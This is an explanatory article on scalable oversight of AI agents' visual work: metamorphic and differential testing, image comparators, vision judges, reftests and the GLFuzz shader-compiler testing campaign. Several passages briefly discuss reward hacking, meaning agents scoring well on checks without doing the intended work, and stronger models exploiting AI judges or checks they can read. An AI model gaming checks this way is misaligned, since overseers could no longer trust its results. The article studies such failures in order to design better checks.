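# Checking AI Work That Has No Answer Key: Graphics, User Interfaces and Scientific Plots

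## Why some AI work has no answer key

AI agents are AI models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a code editor or a web browser. They produce a lot of visual work, including 3D scenes, web pages, app screens and charts of scientific data. An agent usually writes code for this work rather than drawing each pixel. A browser, plotting library or graphics chip then renders the code and its data, which means turning them into the image a viewer sees. Someone then has to decide whether to accept the result. They could check a sum or a translation exercise against an answer key, meaning a known correct output, but a rendered image usually doesn't have one.

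Software testers faced the same problem decades before AI agents existed, and they found ways to check a program indirectly. They change its input and see whether the output changes as it should, compare two programs that ought to agree, or check that a general rule holds for many inputs. These methods take few resources to run and find real faults. They also leave a lot unchecked, which matters to anyone who hopes a few people can supervise many agents.

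### The oracle problem

Testers use the word *oracle* for anything that can settle whether an output is correct, such as an answer key, a specification or a trusted program. They call the lack of an oracle the *oracle problem*. In 1982 the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker described a class of "non-testable" programs, which people write to find answers that nobody knows yet.

*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) covers 694 publications on oracles and related topics from 1978 to 2012. By then, researchers had spent nearly four decades on generating test inputs automatically, which helps little if nobody can judge the outputs. Most of the publications dealt with oracles that testers can write down as a formal specification (317) or derive from other material, such as an older version of the program (245). Only 56 dealt with having no automatic oracle.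 A person must then inspect every output, which limits how fast testing can go.

The same survey defines terms that are useful later. An oracle D is a function that accepts or rejects a test a, and the ground truth G is a perfect oracle, which nobody has except in trivial cases. D is *sound* if everything it accepts is right, D(a) ⇒ G(a), and *complete* if it accepts everything that is right, G(a) ⇒ D(a). An unsound check can pass faulty work (a miss), and an incomplete check can fail acceptable work (a false alarm). In general no real oracle is both sound and complete, so anyone who designs a check has to choose which error to tolerate more of.

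Some faults, such as a crash in a plotting script, are obvious without an answer key. A fault is harder to detect when the script runs without errors but draws the wrong picture.

### Many right answers, costly answers and answers in the viewer's eye

Rendered work can lack an answer key for different reasons. One is that many slightly different images can be acceptable outputs of the same shader, a small program that computes the colour of pixels on a graphics chip. Vulkan is a standard interface through which programs send drawing commands to graphics chips. Its specification "is not pixel exact", according to its *Invariance* appendix, so two chips can both obey the standard and draw different pixels. Donaldson, Evrard and colleagues, in *Automated Testing of Graphics Shader Compilers*, name this looseness as a particular obstacle to testing the compilers that translate shaders for the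 chip. A stored reference image would not solve the problem, because an image that differs from it may still obey the standard. The standard does require identical results when the same implementation repeats the same commands from the same starting state, with an exception for some shaders.

A plot of a simulation does have a right answer, but working it out can take too much computation. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. To confirm an answer by brute force, a tester would have to list every possible path, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the size of the network. A simulation of airflow or heat is no easier to confirm. Even when the numbers are right, the drawing code can mislabel an axis or drop some of the data. Errors of either kind are hard to spot when the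 curve looks smooth and plausible.

A page layout is correct if viewers find it clear. No amount of computing power would produce the correct layout, because correctness depends on what people perceive, and people often cannot say in advance what they want. In *The Verification Horizon* (June 2026), the Qwen Team wrote that users of coding agents in general often cannot state their intention fully until a counterexample exposes what they left out. For example, a client may not think to forbid a menu from covering the logo until they see it happen. People may also disagree about the result. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, observes that when a language model's task has several valid responses, human labellers may differ on what "correct" looks like.

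These differences determine which remedies could work. Where many images are acceptable, the tester needs a comparison that tolerates harmless variation. Where a correct answer exists but takes a lot of work to produce, checking relations between several outputs often works fairly well instead. Where the output is judged by how people perceive it, mechanical rules can catch overlapping boxes and cut-off text, but a person or a model still has to judge the rest. A single dashboard can raise all three problems.

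### More work than its overseers can inspect

An agent's overseer is the person or organisation that must decide whether to accept its work. Scalable oversight is supervision that stays reliable when AI work becomes too large or too difficult for people to inspect. The obvious ways to inspect visual work are reading the code and looking at the pictures, but neither method scales to large or difficult work.

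It is hard to tell from code what a page will look like. Its appearance also depends on the fonts, window width and data in use when it is rendered, and a reviewer reading a stylesheet has to imagine all of these. Screenshots show the result directly, but there can be too many to check. If an app has 40 screens and the overseer wants to see each at three window widths, in two colour themes and five languages, that makes 1,200 screenshots. Reviewing them at ten seconds each takes over three hours, and the overseer has to start again after the agent's next revision.

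Reviewers make mistakes even when they aren't tired. Barr and colleagues cite an experiment with Daikon, a tool that monitors a running program and infers rules the program seems to obey. Some of these rules are wrong, and people are supposed to remove them, but participants in the experiment misclassified half of the incorrect rules. The task involved Java programs, not images, but the result is a reason not to treat human review as the gold standard by default.

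The Qwen Team, which builds the Qwen models at Alibaba, argues that with coding agents, reliably checking a solution is now harder than producing one, though checking used to seem easier. The team says any verifier needs three properties. *Scalability* means that the verifier uses few enough resources to run on everything. *Faithfulness* is how fully the verdict reflects the user's real intention rather than a narrow substitute. *Robustness* means that the verdict stays faithful across varied and hostile inputs, and in particular as the agent gets better at satisfying the verifier.

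The team thinks most existing verifiers achieve only two of the three goals of scalability, faithfulness and robustness. Unit tests, which run code on fixed inputs and compare the results with expected values, are scalable and fairly robust but check only a small part of what the user intended. Language models acting as judges are scalable and faithful, but a stronger model can learn to exploit them. Expert review is faithful and robust but cannot scale.

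Indirect checks like those testers invented probably belong next to unit tests in this scheme. They are mechanical and take little effort to run, but they cover only the part of the intention that somebody wrote down as a rule. The Qwen Team was mainly concerned with verifiers that supply the reward in training, where a model has many chances to learn *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on a check without doing what the check was meant to measure. An overseer whose checks played no part in training is less exposed to this problem, but still faces some of it if the agent can read the checks.

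### Checking a sine function without knowing any sines

*A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) starts with the example of a program that computes sines. The program returns −0.5365 for sin(12), with the angle in radians, and few people could say offhand whether that is right.

Since sin(x) = sin(π − x) for every x, the tester runs the program again on π − 12, which is about −8.858, and compares the two results. If they differ, the program is faulty, and the tester can tell this without knowing either correct value. This identity is a *metamorphic relation*, a rule for how a program's output must change, or stay the same, when the tester changes its input in a known way. Testers call 12 the source input and π − 12 the follow-up input.

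The tester can also compute the sine of 12 with a second mathematics library, preferably one that other people wrote, and investigate any disagreement. This is called *differential testing*. In *property-based testing*, the tester uses the rule that every sine lies between −1 and 1, and has a tool run the program on hundreds of generated inputs to look for violations.

The checks catch different mistakes. The table shows what happens at x = 12 for a few faults that a programmer might plausibly introduce.

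| Fault in the program | sin(x) = sin(π − x) | Second library | Between −1 and 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Returns half the true value | missed | caught | missed |
| Returns double the true value | missed | caught | caught |
| Reads the angle as degrees | caught | caught | missed |
| Reads the angle as degrees, and so does the second library | caught | missed | missed |

Whether a check catches an error depends as much on the inputs as on the rule. At x = 0.3 the doubling program returns about 0.591, which is wrong but well within the permitted range, so the range check would miss it. Comparing against a second library does best in the table, but this requires that such a library exists and doesn't contain the same mistakes. For a new simulation, there may be no second program to compare against.

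Even the sine identity needs some care, because a computer stores π to a limited number of digits and a correct program may return two values that differ in the last place. The tester therefore has to set how close counts as equal. The procedure that checks whether two outputs are close enough is called the *comparator*. A comparator for numbers takes one line of code, but one for images is much harder to write.

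The methods overlap, and their names can be misleading. In their 2018 review, Chen and colleagues define a metamorphic relation as one that links two or more inputs x₁, …, xₙ with the outputs f(x₁), …, f(xₙ) and follows logically from what the function f is supposed to compute. To test a program P, the tester replaces f with P and looks for a violation. The rule −1 ≤ sin(x) ≤ 1 involves a single input, so they do not count it as metamorphic. They also exclude comparing two libraries, since both receive the same input. The relation need not be an equality. For example, Segura and colleagues note that adding a keyword to a search engine query should never increase the number of results.

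In property-based testing, the tester states a rule and searches for inputs that break it. This is broader than metamorphic or differential testing, whose names describe what the tester compares. *How to Specify It!* (Hughes, 2020) lists five kinds of property a tester can write, including metamorphic properties and comparison with a simpler reference program. A metamorphic relation is thus a property that spans several runs, and a property-based tool can generate the inputs for it.

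Relations are useful for oversight because a person writes each one once and a machine applies it as often as needed. Terragni's group applied 36 relations to three language models in about 560,000 tests of language tasks. On average, a relation failed in 18% of its tests. The group examined 937 of the violations by hand and judged about 62% to be real faults and the rest false alarms. If every relation had the same number of tests, 18% would come to roughly 100,000 violations, over a hundred times as many as the group read. So no one has to label every output, but someone still has to sort the real faults from the false alarms. Terragni attributes many of the false alarms to the ambiguity of language and expects cleaner comparisons for code. Pictures plausibly fall between language and code.

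### What a pass is worth

Passing a metamorphic test is evidence that a program is correct, but not proof. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998), which introduced the method, takes from earlier work on program checkers the point that an output the checker rejects is definitely wrong, but one it accepts may be wrong too. Metamorphic relations are properties that every correct program must have, and a faulty program can still have many of them. Hughes gives the example of testing a "reverse" function by checking that reversing a list twice restores the original. A faulty function that returns its input unchanged would pass this test on 100 random lists.

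The strength of the evidence depends on the relations used. Chen and colleagues report in the 2018 review that, in a study of six programs, an average of three to six diverse relations revealed at least 90% of the faults that a true oracle could detect. But the researchers had planted the faults themselves, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that most studies of this sort use small or medium-sized programs or stay within one field. One team tested the GCC and UCC compilers with metamorphic relations and found a single fault in each. Another team used a different, very simple relation and found over 100 faults in GCC and LLVM, so any confidence in GCC based on the first result was misplaced.

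A failed check is stronger evidence than a pass, provided that the rule is correct. Hughes tested a rule that seemed reasonable, that the order of inserting two entries into a lookup table makes no difference. The tool immediately found a counterexample in two entries with the same key, where the later entry correctly replaces the earlier one. The corrected rule also failed, because the two orders produced tables with the same contents but different internal layouts. The program was correct both times; the first failure came from a wrong rule and the second from a comparison that was too strict. Graphics testers have to account for both problems.

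### Programs that can run again and pictures that cannot

These checks require a program that the overseer can run. Barr and colleagues define a metamorphic relation as a constraint on the results of running one program at least twice. Given a plotting script and its data, an overseer can shuffle the rows or convert metres to centimetres, then run the script again and check that the plot changes only as it should. This isn't possible with only the finished image, which has no input to change.

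A web page can be rerun even though it looks like a finished product. A browser renders it afresh each time, so the overseer can load it in a narrower window or with longer text. A screenshot of the page can't be tested this way. The repeat run must also start from the same state as the first, and Barr and colleagues include a "reliable reset" in their formal account of testing for this purpose. Interfaces badly need one because a remembered login or a half-finished animation can change the picture even when the code has no fault.

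Testers can also rerun the agent on a changed request, but this tests the agent rather than the picture already delivered. Because agents tend to produce something different on each run, requiring equal outputs would also raise constant false alarms, so testers of such systems use looser relations or statistics over many runs.

An overseer who has only an image can still apply rules that concern a single output, such as that no label runs off the edge. If the underlying data are available, a second program can draw them for comparison. Otherwise, a person or a *vision judge*, a model that reads images and text and scores or compares rendered outputs, has to decide. An overseer who wants the stronger checks therefore has to ask for the code, data and settings along with the picture when commissioning the work.

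## Deciding whether two images count as the same

Many indirect checks on visual work compare two images that should look alike. A tester might shuffle the rows of a chart's data and expect the same chart, or open a page in two browsers and expect the same page. Even when it is right to expect a match, a comparison that is too strict raises false alarms, and one that is too loose misses faults.

Whether two images count as the same depends on the work. Few people reading a web page would mind if a paragraph moved down by one pixel. But on a chart whose vertical axis runs from 0 to 100 over 400 pixels, moving a point vertically by one pixel changes its value by 0.25. An overseer therefore has to choose a comparison method that suits the job, and every method ignores some differences between images.

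### Counting the pixels that differ

The simplest comparator compares the colours of two same-sized images pixel by pixel and reports the share of pixels that differ, without taking into account what the images depict.

A harmless change to an image can alter over a thousand times as many pixels as a serious error. Suppose an agent's dashboard shows a loss as a profit because a minus sign is missing. The sign might fill 16 of the 1,024,000 pixels in a 1280 by 800 screenshot, so losing it changes 0.0016% of the image. In another run, the only difference is that a paragraph has moved by one pixel, which changes about 2% of the image because the edges of all its letters move too. A threshold must be below 0.0016% to catch the missing sign and above 2% to let the paragraph through, so no single threshold can do both.

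Allowing for small colour differences doesn't solve this. *Reftests*, a web-platform-tests guide for browser developers, describes a tolerance that limits both the number of differing pixels and the largest difference in any colour channel. That largest difference is max |T(x, y, c) − R(x, y, c)|, where T and R are the two images, x and y give the position and c is red, green or blue. Suppose a tester allows up to 300 differing pixels and a colour difference of up to 15 on a scale of 255. An image that is missing a black minus sign on a white background fails, because the pixels where the sign should be differ by 255. The shifted paragraph also fails, because it has black pixels where the original had white ones. Such limits are better suited to faint differences in *anti-aliasing*, the blending of colours along an edge to make it look smooth.

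Web developers use pixel comparison mostly for *visual regression testing*. After each change to the code, a tool takes a new screenshot, compares it with an approved earlier one (the baseline) and sends any difference to a person. Watanabe, Horikawa and colleagues sorted 189 issues that such tests had flagged in open-source projects (*What Are Developers Actually Discussing When Visual Regression Tests Fail?*, 2026). Layout was the largest category, at 39.7%. In 17 cases something had disappeared from the page, and in five the developers could see little or no difference. Some faults came from code changes in apparently unrelated files.

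In one of these cases, a developer argued that the baseline was wrong and the new image was right. A baseline is only an image that somebody approved earlier, so it can be wrong, and an agent's first draft has no baseline to compare against.

Zhang, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pixel Diffs*, measured how well pixel comparison separates real changes from harmless ones. They had a language model make a single edit to each of thousands of web pages, following one of 37 rules, and kept 9,906 pairs of screenshots after people had checked them. Some rules described changes that a reviewer should know about, such as a missing button, and others described harmless noise, such as a slight shift. Plain pixel comparison flagged all the changes, both real and harmless. With some tolerance for colour and anti-aliasing, it flagged 97.9% of the real changes and 93.3% of the harmless ones.

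### Structural similarity

The *structural similarity index*, or SSIM, compares small patches instead of single pixels. Researchers introduced it in 2004 to score image quality, and it became very widely used. Testers usually convert both images to greyscale first. The comparator then moves a window of 11 by 11 pixels across them, giving more weight to pixels near the centre, and computes at each position:

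SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + C₁)(2σ₁₂ + C₂) / ((μ₁² + μ₂² + C₁)(σ₁² + σ₂² + C₂))

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average brightness of the two patches, and σ₁² and σ₂² are their variances, which measure contrast. The covariance σ₁₂ is high when light and dark areas fall in the same places in both patches. The constants C₁ = (0.01 × 255)² and C₂ = (0.03 × 255)² prevent division by zero when the patches are black or flat. Identical patches score 1, and the lowest possible score is close to −1. The comparator averages the scores over the whole image, and people generally consider images indistinguishable if the average is 0.99 or more.

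This averaging hides the missing minus sign. If the sign is eight pixels wide and two high, the window overlaps it at only 216 positions. Even if the score fell from 1 to −1 at all of them, the average for the screenshot would stay above 0.999. A tester could use the lowest local score instead of the average, but then the shifted paragraph would probably fail as well.

*Understanding SSIM* (2020) describes several other weaknesses. Many different colours have the same brightness, so two images with visibly different colours can get a high SSIM score. For example, two lines on a chart could swap colours, and therefore meanings, with little effect on the score. SSIM also exaggerates differences near black. A black image and one with a brightness of 2 out of 255 look the same, but they score about 0.62, while the same gap near white scores almost exactly 1. This could cause false alarms on pages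 with a dark theme. SSIM is also sometimes high along sharp edges even when the error there is as large as elsewhere, which is a problem for charts and interfaces because they consist largely of sharp edges.

Some testers of shader compilers compare colour histograms instead, with a threshold that the next section describes.

### Similarity of image embeddings

An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a neural network computes to represent an image. The networks DINO and CLIP give similar embeddings to images with similar content. The comparator treats the two images' embeddings as vectors u and v and computes the cosine of the angle between them, u·v / (|u||v|), which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

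Training makes these networks insensitive to small changes in position and scale. That helps with the shifted paragraph, but in a chart the positions represent the data. *Visual-ERM* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a chart copy that had a DINO similarity above 0.99 to the original, even though the colour bar, the positions of some bubbles and the vertical axis were wrong.

An embedding comparison also produces only one number, so an overseer who gets a score of 0.97 doesn't know where the images differ. It is probably good enough to catch a blank page or the wrong type of chart, but not to check details. A later section covers what happens when developers train a model to raise such a score.

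### Models that list the differences

Liu and colleagues built Visual-ERM to replace similarity scores with a list of the discrepancies between an original image and an attempted copy. For a chart, this vision judge labels each discrepancy as an error of structure, data, text or style, and gives its location, a short description and a severity from 1 to 3. In the team's labelling instructions, a slightly different shade of colour has severity 1, a missing axis label 2 and a reversed trend 3. Adding up the severities gives a single score when one is needed.

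To train the model, the team needed pairs of images with labelled differences. They started with charts, tables and vector drawings for which they had the source code or markup. They had language models insert errors into the code for some pairs, and had a weaker model try to recreate the code from the picture for others, which produced the kinds of mistakes models make in practice. After rendering the faulty versions, they had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini list the differences. They discarded claims about regions that weren't in the picture and checked the rest against the structure of the original code. They then trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, an open model with eight billion parameters, on about 340,000 of these pairs.

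The team also built a benchmark, VC-RewardBench, with 1,335 pairs of images: 595 of charts, 442 of vector drawings and 298 of tables. Three commercial models labeled a larger pool of pairs, then human reviewers merged the labels and removed doubtful cases. The table gives each model's F1 score out of 100 under strict matching. F1 combines the share of listed errors that are real with the share of real errors that the model lists.

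| Model | Charts | Tables | Vector drawings | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visual-ERM | 39.9 | 56.4 | 28.3 | 42.1 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 38.5 | 48.1 | 33.3 | 40.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 30.1 | 39.3 | 28.5 | 32.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Instruct | 28.0 | 35.7 | 19.4 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, before this training | 3.3 | 7.0 | 6.1 | 5.3 |

The specialised training helped a lot, and the small model overtook an open model almost thirty times its size. But 42 is still a low score. If both shares were equal, the model would have missed 58% of the real errors, and 58% of the errors it listed would have been wrong. The best models of late 2026 are newer than all of these and may do better.

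The benchmark also has limitations. Every pair contains a faulty copy, so the scores don't show how often a model would report a difference between two matching images, which is the false alarm that matters most for a comparator. GPT-5-mini was one of the three models that proposed labels for the benchmark. It also appears to have been the judge that matched the errors a model listed to the labelled ones for the main results, although Liu and colleagues write that it plays no role in evaluation. Visual-ERM's overall score stayed between 40.8 and 43.0 across judges, so the choice of judge matters little. But GPT-5-mini's part in the labelling could still favour a model trained on its labels.

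Telling whether anything important changed is easier than listing every error. Zhang and colleagues trained models to describe the change between two screenshots in a sentence, or to report that nothing had changed. The four models they tested on this task reported between 93.6% and 96.2% of the real changes and ignored between 85.8% and 97.4% of the harmless ones, far better than pixel comparison. Two small general-purpose models without this training did worse. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct ignored only 21.6% of harmless changes, and Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct ignored nearly all of them but reported only 65.7% of the real ones.

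These results probably overstate the trained models' ability. The models learned from edits that followed the same 37 rules as the test edits. Each page had only one edit, and the pages were static and written by a language model, so they may differ from real websites. The researchers also shrank each screenshot to 512 by 512 pixels. At that size, the minus sign from the dashboard would be about three pixels wide and one high. Higher resolution generally improved the descriptions but required more computing power.

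### Comparing what lies beneath the picture

A browser builds each page from a tree of elements, such as headings, buttons and paragraphs. A tester can compare these trees instead of pictures. *Visual Testing of GUIs by Abstraction* (Kraus, Rößler and Sulzmann, 2020) proposes comparing abstract descriptions of the interface that keep the structural relations users care about and leave out unimportant visual changes.

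Comparing the two trees distinguishes the two cases that pixel counting got wrong. If the program left out the minus sign, one tree contains "−250" and the other "250", which is easy to detect. Moving the paragraph by one pixel doesn't change the text or the order of the elements.

The same approach works for other kinds of structure, though each has its own blind spots:

| What the tester compares | What it contains | Example of a fault it can miss |
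| --- | --- | --- |
| Page element tree | Elements, their text and their attributes | A banner covers the checkout button |
| Accessibility tree | The names, roles and states that a browser gives to screen readers | Pale grey text is unreadable on white |
| Vector marks | The shapes in a drawing, with their positions and colours | A filled area hides a line behind it |
| Plotted data arrays | The numbers that a script gives to the plotting library | The axis limits cut off half the points |

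Structural comparison examines the program's instructions to the renderer, which may not match what appeared on screen. A covered button is still in the page tree with the right label. If the font has no minus sign, the tree still contains "−250" while the viewer sees an empty box or nothing before the number. A chart drawn on a web page's canvas, an area that a script paints pixel by pixel, may appear in the tree as a single element whatever it shows. Watanabe and colleagues note that snapshot tests, which compare a component's HTML or similar output, can't catch layout shifts or styling errors.

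A tester can close some of these gaps by adding the computed position, size and colour of each element to the comparison, or by asking the browser which element is on top at a given point. But positions and sizes vary a little between systems, so the tester must again decide how much difference to allow.

Like SSIM, structural scores can hide an error by averaging. One common score for tables counts the edits needed to turn one table's tree into the other's, divides by the size of the larger tree, and subtracts the result from 1. In a table with a hundred nodes, one wrong number lowers this score by at most 0.01. Liu and colleagues found a table that scored 0.92 despite having errors in both its header structure and its numbers. Structural scores can also raise false alarms, because very different code can produce the same picture.

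Comparing images and comparing structure miss different errors, so it makes sense to use both. *Browserbite* (2015) describes a tool that compared screenshots of the same page in different browsers. Without its later filtering step, it missed only 2% of the incompatibilities that people had found by hand. A commercial tool that compared page elements missed more, but a larger share of what it flagged was real, and the two tools did about equally well on a combined score. *Layout Engine Visual Tests (reftest)* (Baron, 2006), Mozilla's testing guide for Firefox, describes tests for printed pages that compare the PDF's page count and text instead of pixels. These can detect text that the browser has wrongly turned into an image, even if it looks fine.

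### Keeping noise out of the pictures

Two screenshots of the same correct page can differ because computers have different fonts and their graphics hardware and software can smooth edges differently. A screenshot may also catch an animation halfway, and dates, adverts and pop-ups change between visits. Sneddon (2021) proposed adding a pixel tolerance to the tests for the WebKit browser engine, partly because edge smoothing (anti-aliasing) differs between the engine's versions for different platforms.

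Random events in a game sometimes change a screenshot more than a bug does. *Automatically Detecting Visual Bugs in HTML5 &lt;canvas&gt; Games* (2022) gives the example of a game in which a Viking should be carrying a log on his shoulders. When the researchers removed the log, the game's random events changed more of the screenshot than the missing log did.

The best remedy is to remove the variation before taking the screenshots. Testers run both versions in the same browser on the same machine, with the same fonts and window size. They can also stop animations, set the clock to a fixed time and give random number generators the same starting value. The browser test suite web-platform-tests waits until the page and its fonts have loaded and the browser has finished painting. A test can delay the screenshot further if a script has not finished.

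*XBIDetective* (2025) describes a tool that uses a vision model to compare browser screenshots. Its results offer some evidence that the comparison is more reliable when the screenshots come from the same browser. The tool raised fewer false alarms and missed fewer real differences when comparing two versions of Firefox than when comparing different browsers. It could also compare 998 sets of screenshots instead of 818, because fewer pages were blocked. Pop-ups such as cookie notices still caused false alarms, even though a script closed the most common types.

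A fixed environment hides faults that appear only with other fonts or hardware. An overseer who cares about those faults can repeat the check in several fixed environments, comparing only images made in the same environment.

Testers can mask content that has to change so that the comparator skips it. Baron recommends placing another element over pixels that may vary rather than loosening the tolerance for the whole test. Any fault under the mask goes unnoticed, so the mask should be as small as possible. Deciding what to mask also requires some knowledge of what the content means. For example, Zhang and colleagues class a change in a displayed count as real but a change in a counter as harmless, though the two might look identical in a screenshot.

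### Testing a page against a simpler page

Browser developers can avoid stored images with *reference tests*, or reftests. They write two pages that should produce the same picture. The test page uses the feature they want to check, and the reference page gets the same result by simpler means. For example, Baron suggests comparing a page whose complicated style rules should make a word green with a page that sets the word to green directly. The browser renders both pages, and the test passes if the images match pixel for pixel. The expected match is a metamorphic relation for the browser, with the two pages as its inputs.

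Because the same browser renders both pages on the same machine, most differences in fonts and hardware affect both images equally. Baron points out that stored images, by contrast, work for only one platform and configuration and stop matching whenever developers deliberately change something like the default font size. The two pages should be as alike as possible apart from the feature under test. For instance, if a reference page imitates a table's default spacing with a fixed margin of three pixels, it will stop matching when the default changes.

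A mismatch test passes only if two images differ. Developers use one when it is hard to write a second page that should look the same as the page being tested, but easy to write one that should look different. For example, justified text is difficult to reproduce by other means, but it should at least differ from left-aligned text.

Small differences remain even between matching pages, so some tests need a tolerance. Baron advises making it as tight as possible, with a lower limit as well as an upper one. If two pages always differ by one colour level in exactly eight pixels, the test should accept only that difference. It will then fail if the difference grows or if somebody fixes it. A tolerance that suits one browser may be too loose for another. In a GitHub discussion, one participant objected to applying the tolerance that one engine needs to another engine that renders the test exactly.

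The method can also work for pages an agent builds. If the layout is complicated, a tester can write a plain page that places the same boxes at fixed positions for one window size, and require the two pages to match. If the agent is rewriting a page's code without meaning to change how the page looks, the old version can serve as the reference. The tester then renders both versions in one session and doesn't need a saved screenshot.

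Some features can't be reproduced by simpler means. The web-platform-tests guide gives the example of underlining, whose correct position and thickness depend on the browser, font and platform. A reference test also misses any fault that affects both pages equally, such as when neither page loads its content and both images are blank.

The comparator can also be faulty. Firefox developer emilio reported in *WPT reftests don't compare pixel count correctly* that a bug in counting differing pixels had made some browser tests appear to pass. Testers can catch such bugs by regularly giving the comparator two images that differ by slightly more than the tolerance and checking that it rejects them.

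## Metamorphic relations and the testing of graphics software

A comparator checks whether two images match, but the tester also needs a reason to expect a match, which a metamorphic relation provides. GLFuzz, a tool that tests the compilers inside graphics drivers, is an unusually well-documented example of such relations applied to rendered images. Its developers recorded its false alarms and their own mistakes as well as the faults it found.

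### The general form

In their 1998 paper, Chen and colleagues presented metamorphic testing as a way to build new tests from each test a program had already passed. They assumed that the program still had errors, and aimed the new tests at likely ones. Suppose a program searches the sorted list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40 and correctly finds 25 in position 6. It should then find the neighbouring numbers 18 and 40 in positions 5 and 7. One of their example programs wrongly skips an entry whenever it moves to the right half of the list, so it finds 25 but reports that 18 and 40 are missing.

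Many relations fit a form that Donaldson and colleagues give in their paper on GLFuzz:

p(f_I(x)) = f_O(p(x)) for every input x

Here p is the function the program should compute, f_I is a change to the input, and f_O is the matching change to the output. For the sine function, both can reverse the sign, since sin(−x) = −sin(x). If the output should stay the same, f_O changes nothing. The tester runs the program in place of p and checks that p(f_I(x)) ≈ f_O(p(x)), where ≈ is the comparator.

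Some metamorphic relations need more than two runs. If the shortest route from A to B passes through C, the distances from A to C and from C to B should add up to the distance from A to B. The tester needs three runs to check this and can't choose C until the first run has produced a route. The general definition of a metamorphic relation covers such cases because it allows two or more inputs. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines a relation as a set R ⊂ Xⁿ × Yⁿ of permitted combinations of n inputs and their outputs.

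To test a graphics program, the tester chooses a source input, such as an existing scene or shader, transforms it, runs the program on both versions and compares the images. If the comparison fails, the tester then shrinks the transformation to the smallest change that still makes it fail.

### Why a shader has no single correct image

GLFuzz tests compilers for GLSL, the shading language of the graphics standard OpenGL. An app or web page contains its shaders as source code, and the driver on each user's device compiles them when the app runs. Developers can't try every compiler in advance, and some may not exist yet when they finish the app.

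The GLSL specification deliberately leaves some details of arithmetic unspecified. Compilers may reorder operations even though rounding can make (a + b) + c differ slightly from a + (b + c). Chips may also round numbers in different ways and treat extremely small numbers as zero. This freedom lets the same shader run fast on very different chips, but it rules out a single reference image.

GLFuzz avoids this problem by running the original shader and its altered versions on the same device. Donaldson (2026) explains in a retrospective on the project that this checks the compiler only against itself, so differences between chips don't affect the comparison. Those differences would affect a comparison between several compilers.

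### Six ways to rewrite a shader

In terms of the general form, x is the shader's code and p compiles and runs it. The change f_I rewrites the code without changing its meaning, and f_O leaves the image unchanged.

A compiler deletes code when it detects that the code has no effect, which would undo much of the rewriting. Donaldson and colleagues prevent this with an extra input called injSwitch, a pair of numbers that the test program sets to 0 and 1 only when the shader runs. The condition "the first number is greater than the second" is therefore always false, but the compiler can't determine this and has to translate any code that depends on the condition. GLFuzz uses the same method to build expressions that always equal true, 0 or 1.

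| Transformation | What GLFuzz does | Why the image should stay the same |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dead code | Inserts part of another shader behind a condition that is always false | The inserted code never runs |
| Dead jump | Inserts a command to leave a loop or function, or to discard the pixel, behind such a condition | The command never runs |
| Live code | Inserts part of another shader that does run, with its variables renamed | The inserted code uses only its own variables |
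| Expression mutation | Replaces an expression e with, for example, e + 0 or e × 1 | The value is the same |
| Vectorisation | Packs several variables into one vector | Only the place where the values are stored changes |
| Control-flow wrapping | Puts existing code inside a loop that runs once or a condition that is always true | The code runs as often as before |

GLFuzz applies these transformations many times at random, often on top of one another. For each new version of the shader, called a variant, it also randomly turns each kind of transformation on or off. The developers had the impression that this stopped one easily triggered fault from turning up repeatedly.

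None of the six edits is certain to preserve the image exactly, because any edit can change which optimisations the compiler applies, and those may change the rounding. GLSL sets no limit on how much the results may shift, so the comparator has to tolerate some difference between images.

The developers compared colour histograms, which count how many pixels fall into each range of colours. Their comparator computed the chi-squared distance, which adds up (a − b)² / a over all the ranges, where a and b are the counts in the original and the variant. It flagged any pair with a distance above 100, a threshold the developers picked after early experiments.

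### Shrinking a failure to a few lines

A flagged variant can contain hundreds of changes, which makes it almost useless to the engineer who has to fix the compiler. GLFuzz therefore undoes a random batch of changes and renders the shader again. If the new image's distance from the original is still above the threshold, GLFuzz keeps the shorter version. Otherwise it restores the batch and tries a smaller one. It stops when undoing any remaining change would bring the distance below the threshold.

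A fault in an NVIDIA compiler shows how small the remaining change can be. The original shader calls a function containing a loop that runs once. Inside the loop, a "continue" command ends the pass before the program reaches a command that would return −1. The function returns 1 instead, and the shader paints every pixel red.

The variant has two extra commands in the loop, each behind the condition "if(false)". Neither can run, yet the compiled shader painted the pixels green, the colour meant for a negative result. NVIDIA traced the fault to the part of its compiler that simplifies loops and branches. Here a literal "false" was enough to trigger it, without a hidden value. The researchers had also simplified the two shaders' shared code by hand until each shader compiled to a single instruction, which made the error easy to see.

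The reduced change gives the engineer a clue to the cause of the fault. It also shows that a small edit to a realistic shader can trigger the fault, so the report is harder to dismiss as an obscure case.

### What the campaign found

The team took 100 shaders from GLSLsandbox.com, a site where enthusiasts share visual effects. They generated 100 variants of each shader for desktop computers, 100 for web browsers and 100 for Android devices, 30,000 in total. They tested 17 combinations of graphics chip and driver from seven designers and found faults in all 17. Some devices crashed so often that the team could not finish testing them, and only eight combinations gave complete or nearly complete results.

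The team logged 71 issues in shader compilers, including a few from extra tests outside the 17 combinations:

| What happened to the issue | Number |
| --- | --- |
| The maker released a fix | 20 |
| The maker promised a fix | 1 |
| The maker confirmed the fault but had not fixed it | 9 |
| The team had reported it and was waiting for a reply | 10 |
| The team had not reported it yet | 8 |
| It did not occur with a newer driver | 13 |
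| The maker no longer supported the device | 3 |
| It turned out not to be a fault | 7 |

Makers had confirmed at least 30 of the 71 when the paper appeared. They may have independently fixed the 13 that vanished, or the newer driver may optimise the code differently, so that the same faults need different variants to trigger them.

Excluding the seven mistaken reports, 33 of the issues were wrong images, 20 were errors during compilation, one was an apparently endless loop, and ten affected security. The worst security issue let a malicious web page on a Samsung phone capture the contents of other browser tabs. The relation mattered most for the wrong images, because crashes and error messages are obvious without it, although the unusual code in the variants helped to trigger them.

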